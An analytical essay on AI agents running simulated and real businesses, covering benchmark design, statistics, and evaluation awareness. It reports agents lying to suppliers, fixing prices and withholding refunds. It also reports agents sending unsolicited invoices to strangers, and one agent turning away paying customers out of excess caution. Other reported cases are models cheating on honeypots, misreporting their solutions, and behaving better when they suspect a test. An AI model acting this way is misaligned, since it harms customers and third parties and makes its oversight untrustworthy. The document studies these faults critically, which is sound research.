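One simulated year produces 60 to 100 million tokens of output. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need about 3,000 hours to read even 60 million tokens. Andon Labs had the same problem with its real vending machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) explains that the company could check nearly all customer interactions by hand but not every token the models produced, so it used other language models to watch for trouble.

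A model that reads transcripts also makes mistakes. If lies are rare, most of the emails it flags may be honest, for the same reason that most of a network defender's alarms are false, but a person can check those emails. Finding the lies that the model missed is harder. If a person reads 300 randomly chosen unflagged emails and finds no lies, the share of lies among all unflagged emails is probably below 1%. Without such a sample, the reliability of a clean record like GPT-6 Astra's depends entirely on how well the model reading the transcripts detects lies.

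The small number of games limits the conclusions even if the readers make no mistakes. Cartels formed in 9 of 12 runs with Fable 5 and 4 of 12 with Opus 4.8, but two equally collusive models would differ by at least that much about 10% of the time. Opus 5.5 did not collude in any of its four games, which is compatible with colluding in up to 53% of games. If its thirty rejections were independent decisions, the upper limit would be about 10% per decision. They were not fully independent, because an agent that has written down a policy against collusion will tend to follow it for the rest of the game.

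Whether a model colludes also depends on its opponents. GPT-5.5 turned down every invitation to collude from Fable 5, but it had taken part in price cartels in earlier games. To measure how collusive a model is, an organiser would have to vary its rivals and include one that proposes a cartel in every game, so that all models have the same opportunity to collude.

### Whether hard play is only obedience

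Critics can reasonably object that Andon Labs encouraged this behavior. It tells agents in Vending-Bench 2 that they will be "judged solely" on their bank balance at the end of the year. An online summary titled *Andon Labs* quotes the Arena prompt for Mythos Preview, in which the company threatened to shut down the less profitable agents. Some of the simulated suppliers are built to cheat, and no real person loses money. On this view, an agent that invents a quote is playing the game it was given, like a poker player who bluffs.

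But telling an agent how it will be judged doesn't give it permission to use any means. Many salespeople live on commission, but few employers would accept that as an excuse for forging a competitor's quote. Poker players have all agreed to rules that allow bluffing, whereas Vending-Bench agents also lie to honest suppliers and overcharge customers who have agreed to no such rules.

The agents' behaviour also counts against the objection. GPT-5.5 refused every cartel while Fable 5 proposed them, though both were competing for profit in the same games. GPT-6 Astra earned more than any of the agents that lied, so doing well didn't require lying. Opus 5 and Fable 5 both identified price-fixing as illegal before pursuing it, which makes it unlikely that they thought the prompt had made it legitimate.

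The objection still has some force. When Opus 4.8 was deciding whether to collude, it looked for a rule against it, noted that agents could report each other for "unfair behavior", and found nothing that ruled out coordinating prices. It was trying to work out what the designers allowed, so a plain rule might have stopped it. Andon Labs observes that when Opus 4.8 did decline to misbehave, it seemed to fear the consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about ethics and integrity. An agent that behaves well out of fear will probably behave worse once it notices that management never acts on reports. The results show how agents behave when they have a profit target and no stated limits, but they can't show whether the same agents would break an explicit rule.

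A variant of the same game could settle whether the obedience explanation is right. One group of agents would get the usual prompt, and a second would get that prompt with a few added rules: make no false statements to suppliers, make no agreements with rivals about prices or products, and pay valid refunds. A third group would be told that any tactic is acceptable because everyone is playing a game. The seeds, opponents and scoring would stay the same. If the explanation is right, misconduct should nearly vanish under the rules, and the second and third groups should differ sharply. If agents still fix prices under an explicit ban, the explanation fails and the finding becomes much more serious. The difference in profit between the groups would also show how much the misconduct was worth.

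The experiment is affordable. If an agent fixes prices in 75% of games without the rules and in 25% with them, about 12 games per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If an Arena game costs as much as a solo run, the 24 games for the first two groups would cost about $11,400 in Opus 5.5 fees, plus the fees for its opponents. The designer should decide beforehand whether the opponents get the rules too. If only one agent has them, the test also measures how much an honest agent loses by competing against dishonest ones.

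Nobody appears to have published this comparison for Vending-Bench Arena. The closest evidence comes from the Manager Coercion Benchmark, which tests AI systems that manage other AI systems. According to TechRepublic, a clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. That suggests explicit rules would help in the Arena, but agents there earn money by fixing prices, and an instruction is easier to obey when the agent gives up nothing by obeying it.

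### Cooperation and collusion in simpler games

Small games make it easier to change the instructions and see the effect. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had agents built on Gemini Pro bid for shares of a network's capacity over ten rounds. In the two-player version, the whole capacity is worth 2 to either agent, and each gets a share in proportion to its bid. In equilibrium both bid 0.5, so each gets half the capacity, worth 1, for a profit of 0.5. If both bid only 0.1, each still gets half but profits by 0.9. Each agent then has a strong incentive to cheat, because raising its bid to about 0.35 while the other stays at 0.1 earns it 1.21 in that round and leaves the other with 0.35.

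When Yao and colleagues told the agents to consider only the current round, the agents played the equilibrium. In a second game, in which the agents chose quantities, a prompt to maximise the total over all rounds made them change their actions slowly, and their final choices depended on their first moves. In the bidding game, the agents cooperated reliably when given a longer prompt, which explained that lower bids would benefit everyone and advised them to signal with a low bid, match a cooperative opponent and punish a greedy one. In one run, an agent cut its bid to 0.1 while its opponent bid 0.2. It made 0.57 and decided to hold its bid and wait for the other to follow.

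Yao and colleagues conclude that language-model agents tend to cooperate when given the opportunity. But much of that cooperation came from their prompt, which contained most of the tit-for-tat strategy. The result is better evidence that a few sentences of instruction can move the same model from competition to cooperation. This makes it more important to publish the Arena's exact prompts. Cooperation among bidders also benefits only the bidders. The seller of the capacity receives 0.2 instead of 1, just as customers pay more when vending-machine operators stop competing.

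Agents that have begun to collude may also be slow to stop. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied pairs of agents that had to check each other's work under a rule they could not satisfy, with a reward that favoured approving it anyway. Once a pair had begun to approve unchecked work, Cahyono saved its history and restarted the pair from that point under changed conditions. The pairs went on approving unchecked work after learning that the reward had ended, and a penalty had no significant effect. Replacing one partner after the reward had ended broke up the collusion. The remaining agent still approved some unchecked work, but the newcomer never did. If the reward remained, the newcomer soon joined in, even when it was a different model.

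Erasing the agents' memory ended the collusion in every case, but erasing only part of it often did not. Repairing the task so that agents could check the work properly also ended the collusion at once. The effect of the repair limits the comparison with vending machines, whose operators can always choose to compete honestly. But Arena agents keep notes from month to month, so a price agreement made in January may still be in their notes in December. Tests of explicit rules in the Arena should therefore introduce them on the first day in some games and after a cartel has formed in others, because a rule that prevents collusion may not be enough to end it.

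## Checking whether simulated results hold in the real world

The agents that fixed prices in Vending-Bench Arena were selling to simulated customers, who nearly always bought the cheapest drink. Real customers may care less about price, in which case a cartel or a price war would produce different profits than in the simulator. Whether simulated results hold in the real world depends on several kinds of realism, which a designer can check separately.

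### Where a simulator can be wrong

In a simulated shop, the customers' behaviour has the most direct effect on the score. For the original Vending-Bench, Backlund and Petersson had GPT-4o choose three numbers for each product: its usual daily sales *b*, a reference price *r*, and its price elasticity *e*, which is how strongly sales respond to price. Leaving out the adjustments for weather, season, weekday and product variety, a simple version of the rule is

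*q* = *b* · [1 − *e* · (*p* − *r*) / *r*]

where *p* is the agent's price and *q* is the number sold. Suppose a drink costs the agent $1, its reference price is $2, and it usually sells 10 a day.

| Price | Daily profit if *e* = 1 | Daily profit if *e* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| $2.50 | $11.25 | $7.50 |

If the simulator uses an elasticity of 1 and the true value is 2, an agent that always charges $2.50 will beat one that always charges $2.00 in the test and lose to it in a real shop. An error in *b* matters less, because halving *b* halves every agent's profit on sales but leaves their ranking the same, unless the daily fee then bankrupts one of them.

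Designers can easily replace a language model's estimate of elasticity with a measurement. A real machine could charge $2.00 on some days and $2.50 on others, chosen at random. With these numbers, about two weeks at each price would usually be enough to tell an elasticity of 1 from one of 2. Designers can also check simulated suppliers by comparing their discounts with those real wholesalers offer in response to the same emails. If the simulated suppliers discount more readily than real ones, the test overrates agents that haggle.

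The rules of the world include delivery times, fees, laws and physical facts. Designers can take many of these from records, but for quantities that vary, they should copy the whole distribution, not just the average. If simulated deliveries always take three days, an agent that reorders when it has three days' stock never runs out, but it would lose a week of sales if a real delivery took ten days. Other rules are hard to list in advance. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes a café that Andon Labs opened in 2026, where an agent named Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. A simulator that tracked only stock and prices would have accepted the order.

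A simulator also limits what an agent can try. To estimate how much it leaves out, a designer can go through the log of a real business run by an agent and count how many of the agent's actions are possible in the simulator. Missing actions can make an agent look worse if they would have been profitable, or better if they would have been harmful.

Early results can mislead, so the length of a test matters. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) described Mona's café two weeks after it opened. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days and that the agent's token costs often matched or exceeded the day's revenue. In a simulator, the designer can check how well the ranking after two weeks predicts the ranking after a year, and extend the test if it predicts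 badly.

The stakes are the hardest part to simulate, because no simulated loss hurts anyone. Unrealistic stakes mainly distort how the agent behaves. A designer can vary what the agent is told about who will bear a loss and see whether its behaviour changes, but this doesn't show what it would do if it believed the loss was real.

### Project Vend

Anthropic and Andon Labs began moving the vending business out of the simulator in 2025. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack. Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. They also played the wholesaler without telling the agent, so part of the trial was still simulated.

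The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, but the agent only said it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It sold soft drinks for $3 next to a fridge where employees could get the same drink free. It lost the most on metal cubes, which customers had requested as a joke and which it sold below cost. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced that it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days.

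By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than $14,000 in total sales. None had made a meaningful profit, although staff regularly stepped in. One agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of that credit. Customers at every location tried to trick the agents several times a day, which made the machines a good test of resistance to manipulation but a poor guide to profits in an ordinary office.

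The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the phase went on. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, compare prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. One of the most useful changes was a fixed procedure that made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

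Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. An improvement in one figure can therefore be misleading. The new agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It used the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses. Anthropic changed models, tools, instructions and locations during the project, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

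The agents remained easy to fool. When Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test a machine, the reporters talked it into giving away its stock. But Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) in June that the machine at Anthropic was doing so well that "I don't actually think humans can do much better." This is hard to reconcile with Andon Labs' estimate that, in its own simulator, a good human strategy would earn about four times as much as the best model. That estimate may be too high, or skill may matter less in running an office machine. Petersson's remark is also an opinion from someone with a stake in the business. Having a person run a similar machine for a few months would allow a proper comparison.

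### What went back into the simulator

Most of the new difficulties in Vending-Bench 2 are based on real suppliers, deliveries and complaints. Andon Labs also gave the simulated agents better tools for notes and reminders. But its published list of changes does not include customers who plead for discounts, the most persistent problem in the real shops. A model that gives in to every customer could therefore do better in the simulator than in a real shop.

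Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 gave too much away in real shops, while Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 had the opposite fault in the simulator, where they withheld refunds they owed. Both the models and the settings differ, so we can't tell from this comparison which is responsible. Running one of the newer models in an office machine with the same instructions would help to answer this.

### A shop and a café

Later trials were larger. In 2026 Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave a Claude-based agent named Luna $100,000 to run it. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter who visited on a sunny weekday afternoon, five months after the shop opened, and found that it was empty and Luna had $60,000 left. At that rate, the remaining money would last another seven or eight months. One of the clerks said, "It's almost like I'm running the store",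 and described Luna as an AI with a checklist.

Some of the harm from mistakes in these shops falls on their employees. Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written. The dismissal may have been justified, and a human manager might have acted sooner.

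The losses alone don't show that the agents are bad managers, because many new shops and cafés lose money under human managers too. Each trial has one agent, one location and no similar human-run business for comparison, so the most useful findings are the specific mistakes that staff and visitors recorded.

### Make Me a Million-Bench

*Make Me a Million-Bench* has more businesses and a common set of rules. Faisal gives the fullest account of the first results, which Andon Labs published on 5 December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each. Every business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, email, a browser and web hosting, and the agent could create other agents to help. The agents had to invent something to sell that a customer could not get by asking a chatbot. They also had to deliver within 24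 hours and make refunds easy, and they could not contact strangers to make sales. The businesses launched on 30 November and ran for 77 hours.

All 15 lost money. The losses that Andon Labs lists for each business allow a rough check on how much the ranking means.

| Model | Average loss | Standard error | Smallest and largest loss | Sales | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $89 | $43 | $18 and $254 | 0 | $0 |
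| Claude Fable 5.2 | $203 | $76 | $95 and $503 | 11 | $698 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $256 | $33 | $130 and $311 | 1 | $128 |

Astra's lead over Neon is about three times its standard error, so it is probably real. The gap between Astra and Fable is only 1.3 times its standard error, and the gap between Fable and Neon is 0.6 times, so luck could easily explain either. Much of Fable's result comes from one of its five businesses, which sold same-day funeral programmes. The programmes brought in $338, the most of any of Fable's products, but the business lost $503, so it must have spent about $841. Fable's other four businesses lost an average of $128.

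An idle agent would have beaten all 15 businesses, and Astra came close to being idle. Its advertising came to only $65 for each business. It would not agree to the terms of service of websites that its businesses needed, and it read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Andon Labs concluded that Astra had calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable choice. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Andon Labs added that this calculation was based more on pessimism than on data. The score doesn't show whether Astra correctly judged that no business would make a profit in three days or was simply unwilling to try.

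Fable would probably have come close to breaking even if it had turned clicks into sales at the rate of a typical business run by people. All the sales in the trial came through Google advertisements, and 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business. Fable's 11 sales imply about 650 clicks, which at 4% would have produced 26 sales and about $1,650 in revenue, against total spending of $1,711. This estimate assumes that the extra sales would have cost nothing to deliver, and it leaves out the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs did not publish.

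Seventy-seven hours is long enough to see whether an agent can open a business, find a customer and deliver a product. The trial also produced some evidence about conduct. Neon twice entered an invented birth date on a form and promised customers things it did not yet have, while Fable refused to give a false birth date. But the trial is too short to be a useful measure of profit. A business that costs $200 to set up and then earns $10 a day would be down $168 after 77 hours but up $3,450 after a year. Reviews, repeat customers and search rankings also take weeks to build up, and early December is an unusual time for a shop that sells Christmas services.

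The trial also put little pressure on the agents' budgets, since even the worst business still had half its money at the end. A longer version could let the agents continue until they ran out of money or reached a fixed date some months later. An easier change would be to report setup costs separately from daily profit, so readers could see which businesses were improving.

### When strangers pay for the test

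The rule against contacting strangers looks sensible given the results of an earlier trial without one. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs describes giving seven models $300 each, an unrestricted computer, 72 hours and the instruction "Make as much money as you can, starting now." The agents sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors to their websites. Their only revenue was $5 that one agent paid itself.

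Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers from an internet forum and sent them advertisements for a service that rewrote CVs. One recipient complained publicly of getting about three emails a day. Qwen 3.8 offered paid reviews of computer code and sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. Stripe, the payment company, emails every invoice to the customer, so Qwen 3.8 then used it to send 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, to people who had ordered nothing. Its reasoning included the question of whether this was too aggressive and the conclusion that it was "a legitimate sales action." Grok 4.5 did the same with invoices totaling $81.

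Bottleneck Labs stopped both runs and cancelled the invoices. But the recipients had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and some might have paid by mistake. The organisers could have prevented this by having a person approve outgoing messages, capping the number of messages, or limiting invoices to customers who had placed an order. Such controls make a trial less realistic, because an agent in ordinary use may not have them, but protecting the recipients would have been worth that loss here.

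Compute costs can also matter a lot. In the trial, the agents spent about $360 on their businesses, while their model calls cost about $2,800, or $400 per agent. If model calls also cost $400 per business in Make Me a Million-Bench, Fable's average loss would be about $600 instead of $203. This is only a rough estimate because the models and set-ups differ. Several agents limited their costs by sleeping, one of them for more than 40 hours straight.

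### A trading contest with real money

Financial markets seem well suited to a real-world trial because an agent can trade within seconds and its score is never in dispute. In Alpha Arena, which the company Nof1 ran in October and November 2025, six models each traded cryptocurrency derivatives with $10,000 of real money for about 17 days. Qwen3 Max won, gaining about 22%. DeepSeek gained about 5%, and the other four lost between 31% and 63%, with GPT-5 losing the most. Newer models have long since replaced all six.

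Luck could have produced nearly all of this ranking. The models traded with borrowed money, which magnifies gains and losses. If a coin typically moves 2.5% in a day, a position four times the size of the account changes the account's value by about 10%. Over 17 days, independent daily moves of that size typically add up to about 10% × √17 ≈ 41%. Among six traders with no skill and unrelated positions, the best would on average finish about 100 percentage points ahead of the worst, which is more than the actual gap of 85 points.

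More trades don't solve the problem, because trading skill takes a long time to distinguish from luck. Investors often measure skill with the Sharpe ratio, which is the average yearly return above a safe investment, divided by the typical yearly variation in returns. A trader with a ratio of 1, which is very good, would still be behind the safe investment after 17 days about 41% of the time. An organiser would need about eight years of results to have an 80% chance of confirming that trader's skill. The contest is better evidence about habits, such as how much each model borrows or how often it trades, because every decision reveals them.

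### Turning records into repeatable tests

Real trials include every rule and customer that a simulator might leave out, but they run in real time. A run of the original Vending-Bench covered months of trading in five to ten hours, and a designer could repeat it with the same settings. By the end of a year-long real trial, the model is out of date. Nobody can replay the trial with a different agent, and a mistake may harm someone.

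As a compromise, a designer can take the log of a real shop, including its deliveries, supplier emails, customer requests and weather, and feed the same events to each new agent. Security researchers already do something similar when they build a practice website around a weakness from a real case, as Wiz Research and Irregular did.

A log records only what followed from the choices the shop made. If the shop charged $2.00, the log doesn't show how many people would have paid $2.50. The simplest remedy is to test the agent only on outcomes that the log records, for example by having it forecast next week's sales at the price the shop did charge. Another is to reuse only events that the agent could not have influenced, such as the weather or a supplier's bankruptcy, and to simulate the rest.

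A third method works if the shop chose some of its actions at random and recorded the probabilities. The expected result of a new agent is then

*V* = (1/*n*) · Σᵢ [π(*a*ᵢ) / μ(*a*ᵢ)] · *r*ᵢ

where *r*ᵢ is the result on day *i*, μ(*a*ᵢ) is the probability with which the shop chose that day's action, and π(*a*ᵢ) is the probability that the new agent would have chosen it. Suppose the shop charged $2.50 on 20 days out of 100 and averaged a profit of $7.50 on those days. For an agent that always charges $2.50, each of those days counts five times (1 / 0.2) and the other days count zero, so the estimate is 20 × 5 × 7.50 / 100 = $7.50 a day.

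This works well for single decisions but badly for long runs. If the agent's choice has a 50% chance of matching the shop's each day, only about one in a billion month-long records will match throughout. Records also omit lost demand, because a product that has run out shows zero sales however many people wanted it. Once a company publishes its records, later models may train on them.

Simulation is more promising for studying agents' conduct. Bottleneck Labs has published the full logs of its seven agents, so a designer could give twenty new agents Qwen 3.8's history up to the moment its email was blocked and let them continue from there. The designer would connect them to a fake payment service so that no stranger receives an invoice. The share of agents that start sending invoices would show how common the fault is.

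### Measuring carry-over directly

The most direct check is to run the same agents in the simulator and in the real setting, rank them in both, and compare the two orders. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ *d*ᵢ² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

Here *n* is the number of agents and *d*ᵢ is the difference between agent *i*'s two ranks. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0.

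No such study of Vending-Bench appears to be public. Anthropic presented Project Vend as a way to see how the simulated research translates to the physical world, but it tried only a few models, one after another, while changing their tools. Make Me a Million-Bench ran three models at once, but only Fable 5.2 also appears in the Vending-Bench 2 standings given earlier. If GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon are used in place of their close relatives, the simulator's order is Gemini, GPT and Claude, while the order by real profit is GPT, Claude and Gemini. The rank correlation is −0.5, which is almost no evidence because three agents in random order would give −0.5 or lower half the time.

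A useful study needs more agents. If the true correlation is 0.7, about 14 agents would give an 80% chance of detecting it, and a correlation of 0.5 would take about 30. Noise increases the number of agents needed. If luck accounts for 10% of the variation in simulated scores and 60% of the variation in real ones, a true correlation of 0.8 will be measured as 0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.48. A low correlation could therefore mean that the simulator is unrealistic or that the real trial was too short.

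A high correlation can also be misleading, because newer models are better at most things. A coding test might predict shop profits as well as Vending-Bench does, in which case the simulator would add no predictive value. The study should compare the two tests' predictions and include several models of similar general ability.

Agents could share shops in the real half of the study. With 14 agents and seven vending machines, every agent could run every machine for a week, in random order, over 14 weeks. Giving each agent the same seven locations would remove one large source of luck. The organisers would have to reset stock and prices at each handover so that no agent inherited another's mistakes. A week per machine would test pricing, buying and resistance to pleading customers, but not whether an agent can keep a business going for a year.

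## When agents recognise the test

A simulator can mislead its designer if the agent works out that the customers are not real, even when every price and delivery time is accurate. *Evaluation awareness* is an agent's recognition that it is in a test, whether or not it says so. It is a separate problem if the agent knows the particular test from its training data, because it may then know the rules, the traps and what worked for earlier players. New product names and prices would make that knowledge less useful, but they would not stop an agent from recognising a test because the suppliers seem implausible.

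### Claude Fable 5.2 on Vending-Bench 2

新智元, relaying a post by Andon Labs, reports that in November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 remembered the 2025 paper by Backlund and Petersson. It correctly recalled that each product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. When a supplier went out of business, the agent took it for a set-up. It also treated a customer's complaint as an exam question and suspected that its trading partners were fake. Its suspicions were partly right, since Andon Labs' public description of the benchmark mentions dishonest suppliers, supplier failures and sudden refund demands.

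An agent that remembered the paper could have made more money. In the simple version of the paper's demand rule, sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, so an agent that knows this can work out the whole line from sales at two prices. If a drink sells 10 a day at $2.00 and 5 a day at $2.50, it will sell none at $3.00. If each drink costs the agent $1, the most profitable price is halfway between $1 and $3, which is $2.00. An agent that didn't know the shape of the rule would have to try more prices to be sure of the best one.

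Fable 5.2 gained little from this advantage. It placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices, and bargained weakly, paying about 40% more for the same goods. It finished twelfth among more than sixty models, with 42% less money than the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon.

An overly suspicious agent can mistake small orders for the sensible choice. Suppose an agent can buy 500 cans at $1.00 in one order, or 50 at a time at $1.40. The large order saves $200 if the supplier is honest. If the supplier is a fraud, the agent loses $500 on the large order but only $70 on a first small one, a difference of $430. The large order is therefore better if the chance of fraud is below 200 / (200 + 430), or about 32%. If one supplier in ten is a fraud and the agent believes it is one in two, it will order small every time and give up an average of $137 each time it needs 500 cans. An agent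 can also be too trusting, as Opus 4.8 was with fraudulent wholesalers, and it would have done better with a little of Fable 5.2's suspicion.

Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to Fable 5.2's reluctance to take risks. The agent also had trouble keeping track of things. In June, Andon Labs had found that its predecessor, Fable 5, earned less than Opus 4.7 at every reasoning setting. How much the 40% overpayment could explain depends on what the goods normally cost. If they cost half of their selling price, it cuts the profit on each item by 40%, which is nearly the whole gap to Gemini, but if they cost a quarter, it cuts the profit by only 13%. An agent may also bargain badly without suspecting that it is being tested.

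Recognising a test raises an agent's score when the agent guesses correctly what the test rewards. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes a training task where Fable 5.2 knew the published answer was wrong but suspected the answer key would still reward it. The model reasoned that it would lose points by answering honestly, and in such cases it sometimes gives the answer it expects to be rewarded. A simulated business has no answer key, so an agent that tries to please its examiners has to guess what they want, and Fable 5.2 seems to have guessed that they wanted caution.

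### Measuring the effect

One way to measure the effect is to tell the agent it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this with a *honeypot*, a task that offers the agent a tempting way to cheat. Some runs used the ordinary prompt, and others began with an extra line saying that the environment "is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% of runs to 7%, while Fable 5.1's rate went from 57% to 53%.

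About 31 runs of each version are enough to detect a drop from 34% to 7% with the usual 80% probability. Detecting a drop from 57% to 53% would take about 2,400, so Fable 5.1 may not have reacted to the line. The experiment also used only one cue, chosen because it had been the most telling in earlier work, and peralice calls the results very tentative because they come from a couple of days' research. From the line, the agent learns both that it is in a test and that the test is about behaviour. A third set of runs, with a line about a benchmark that measures speed, would show which of these matters.

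The post's original title was "Fable 5.2 is Very, Very Paranoid", which peralice changed after a reader's comment raised doubts. On a larger set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Fable 5.2 looked so honest that peralice at first suspected the graders of raising false alarms, but then found that the model had been lying about its solutions, describing them with numbers slightly different from those in its code. It also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose marking had known flaws. Overall, peralice thinks Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak marking about as much as Opus 5.5 does, which would mean that its low cheating rate on honeypots partly reflects skill at spotting them.

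In Anthropic's safety report for Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity goes through each transcript of an automated behaviour audit, and a judge scores the evidence of evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These findings are also relevant to Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

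A score of 6 requires that the model treated the situation as a test *and* that this shaped a concrete choice. A model that notices the test and carries on as before scores between 2 and 5, so Mythos 5.2 may have noticed in many more cases than the 43%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic reports almost nothing about how much the choices changed or in which direction. A model that writes a slightly more careful email when it suspects a test could get the same 43% as one that decides not to steal. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks it to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, a property cheema calls *evaluation invariance*. If a model recognised every test but never changed its behaviour in response, its test results would be as good a guide as ever.

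The size of the effect matters because ordinary test results already contain some of it. Suppose an agent cheats at a rate *c* when it doesn't suspect a test and at a rate *k* when it does, and it suspects one by itself in a share *a* of runs. The measured rate is then

*m* = *a* · *k* + (1 − *a*) · *c*

In peralice's figures, *m* is 34% and *k* is 7%. If Fable 5.2 never suspected a test in runs without the added line, *c* is also 34%. If it suspected one in 43% of those runs, *c* is 54%, and if it did so in half of them, *c* is 61%. The 43% comes from quite different tasks, so none of these values of *c* is an estimate of the true rate. They do show that a test without any cue can badly understate misconduct, and that comparing runs with and without a cue understates how much awareness changes behaviour.

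A year earlier, outside testers at Apollo Research had the same difficulty with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fortune (2025) reports that they could not rule out that awareness of being tested explained part of the model's low rate of deception. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn describes a small training run in which the model's awareness rose even though the researchers had removed every example that mentioned being in a test. He expects the same in any modern model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

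### Why contests are easy to recognise

An agent can sometimes recognise a test from its prompt. The Vending-Bench 2 prompt includes the statements that the agent works for a company called "Vendings and Stuff" and that its performance "will be evaluated after a year". Deleting such lines would not be enough to hide the test, because the simulated setting is also simpler than real life. It has one goal and a fixed end date. The inbox refreshes overnight and contains almost nothing unrelated to the business. Every tool works on exactly the objects that matter, and everyday problems such as tax returns or broken locks never come up.

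Opponents also often tempt the agent more readily than real ones would. A test of honesty needs a situation in which the agent would gain by lying, so a refund request arrives when nobody is checking, or a rival suggests a cartel in its second email. Real businesses face such temptations, but seldom so many in so short a time. The temptations that make the test informative therefore also help agents recognise it.

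Long runs also let weak clues accumulate. Each clue multiplies the odds that the agent should give to being in a test:

odds after = odds before × P(clue | test) / P(clue | real work)

Suppose an agent starts out believing there is a 10% chance that it is being tested, or odds of 1 to 9, and each clue it notices is twice as likely to appear in a test as in real work. Five independent clues raise the odds to 32 to 9, a probability of 78%. Ten raise them to 1,024 to 9, or more than 99%. If a designer removes half of the ten clues, the agent is still 78% sure that it is being tested. A run of several thousand messages gives the agent many more than ten chances to notice something odd.

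### Remedies and their limits

Changing the simulator's parameters for each run, such as prices, product names, suppliers and locations, makes memories of those details useless, but it doesn't help when the agent remembers the form of a rule. The two-price trick works for any straight-line demand rule, whatever the elasticity, so the designer would also have to change the rule's shape, for instance by having some customers refuse to pay more than a round number. Each new version may also be harder or easier than the last. To keep results comparable, the designer can run one or two old models on every version and use the change in their scores to adjust the others.

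A stronger safeguard is to keep one variant unpublished and compare scores on it with scores on the public version. If most models earn about as much on both, but one earns $15,000 on the public version and $10,000 on the private one, prior knowledge of the public version probably raised that model's score. However, outsiders can't check an unpublished simulator for mistakes. It also doesn't stay secret for long, because an agent that runs on its developer's servers sends every message of the test through them, so the developer may hold a complete record after the first run. Even while the variant is secret, this only keeps agents from relying on memory, and an agent that has never seen the test can still notice that it is being tested.

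Building tests from real records makes it harder for models to recognise that they are being tested. Ivanov, who created a set of alignment tests called LURE, reports making them indistinguishable from data from real use, and accepts that models may then suspect a test during real work too. That trade-off is good for a model that behaves better when it suspects a test, as Fable 5.2 did in the honeypot, but bad for one that treats a test as a game in which nobody gets hurt. Replayed records of real shops would be similarly realistic, but only within the limits of what a log can show.

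A designer can measure how much an agent reacts to a test, instead of trying to hide the test, by pairing runs with and without a cue that it is one. In a contest, both sets of runs can use the same seeds and opponents, and the designer can compare profit as well as conduct. If an agent's balances vary as much as GPT-6 Astra's appear to, detecting a $2,000 effect on profit would take about 23 runs with the cue and 23 without. The opposite cue, a statement that the customers are real, is of limited use because a suspicious agent may not believe it. If developers often make such statements falsely, models also have good reason to doubt true ones.

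Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can directly change how aware it is of being tested, without changing the cues in the test. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes identifying patterns of activity linked to test awareness in several open models, then strengthening or weakening them while the model works. It reports that awareness can make models aim at passing the test, but can also make them more willing to comply with harmful requests when these seem to have no real consequences. Weakening one pattern may disturb others, so a change in behaviour isn't always due to awareness alone.

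### Whether misconduct in a game predicts misconduct outside

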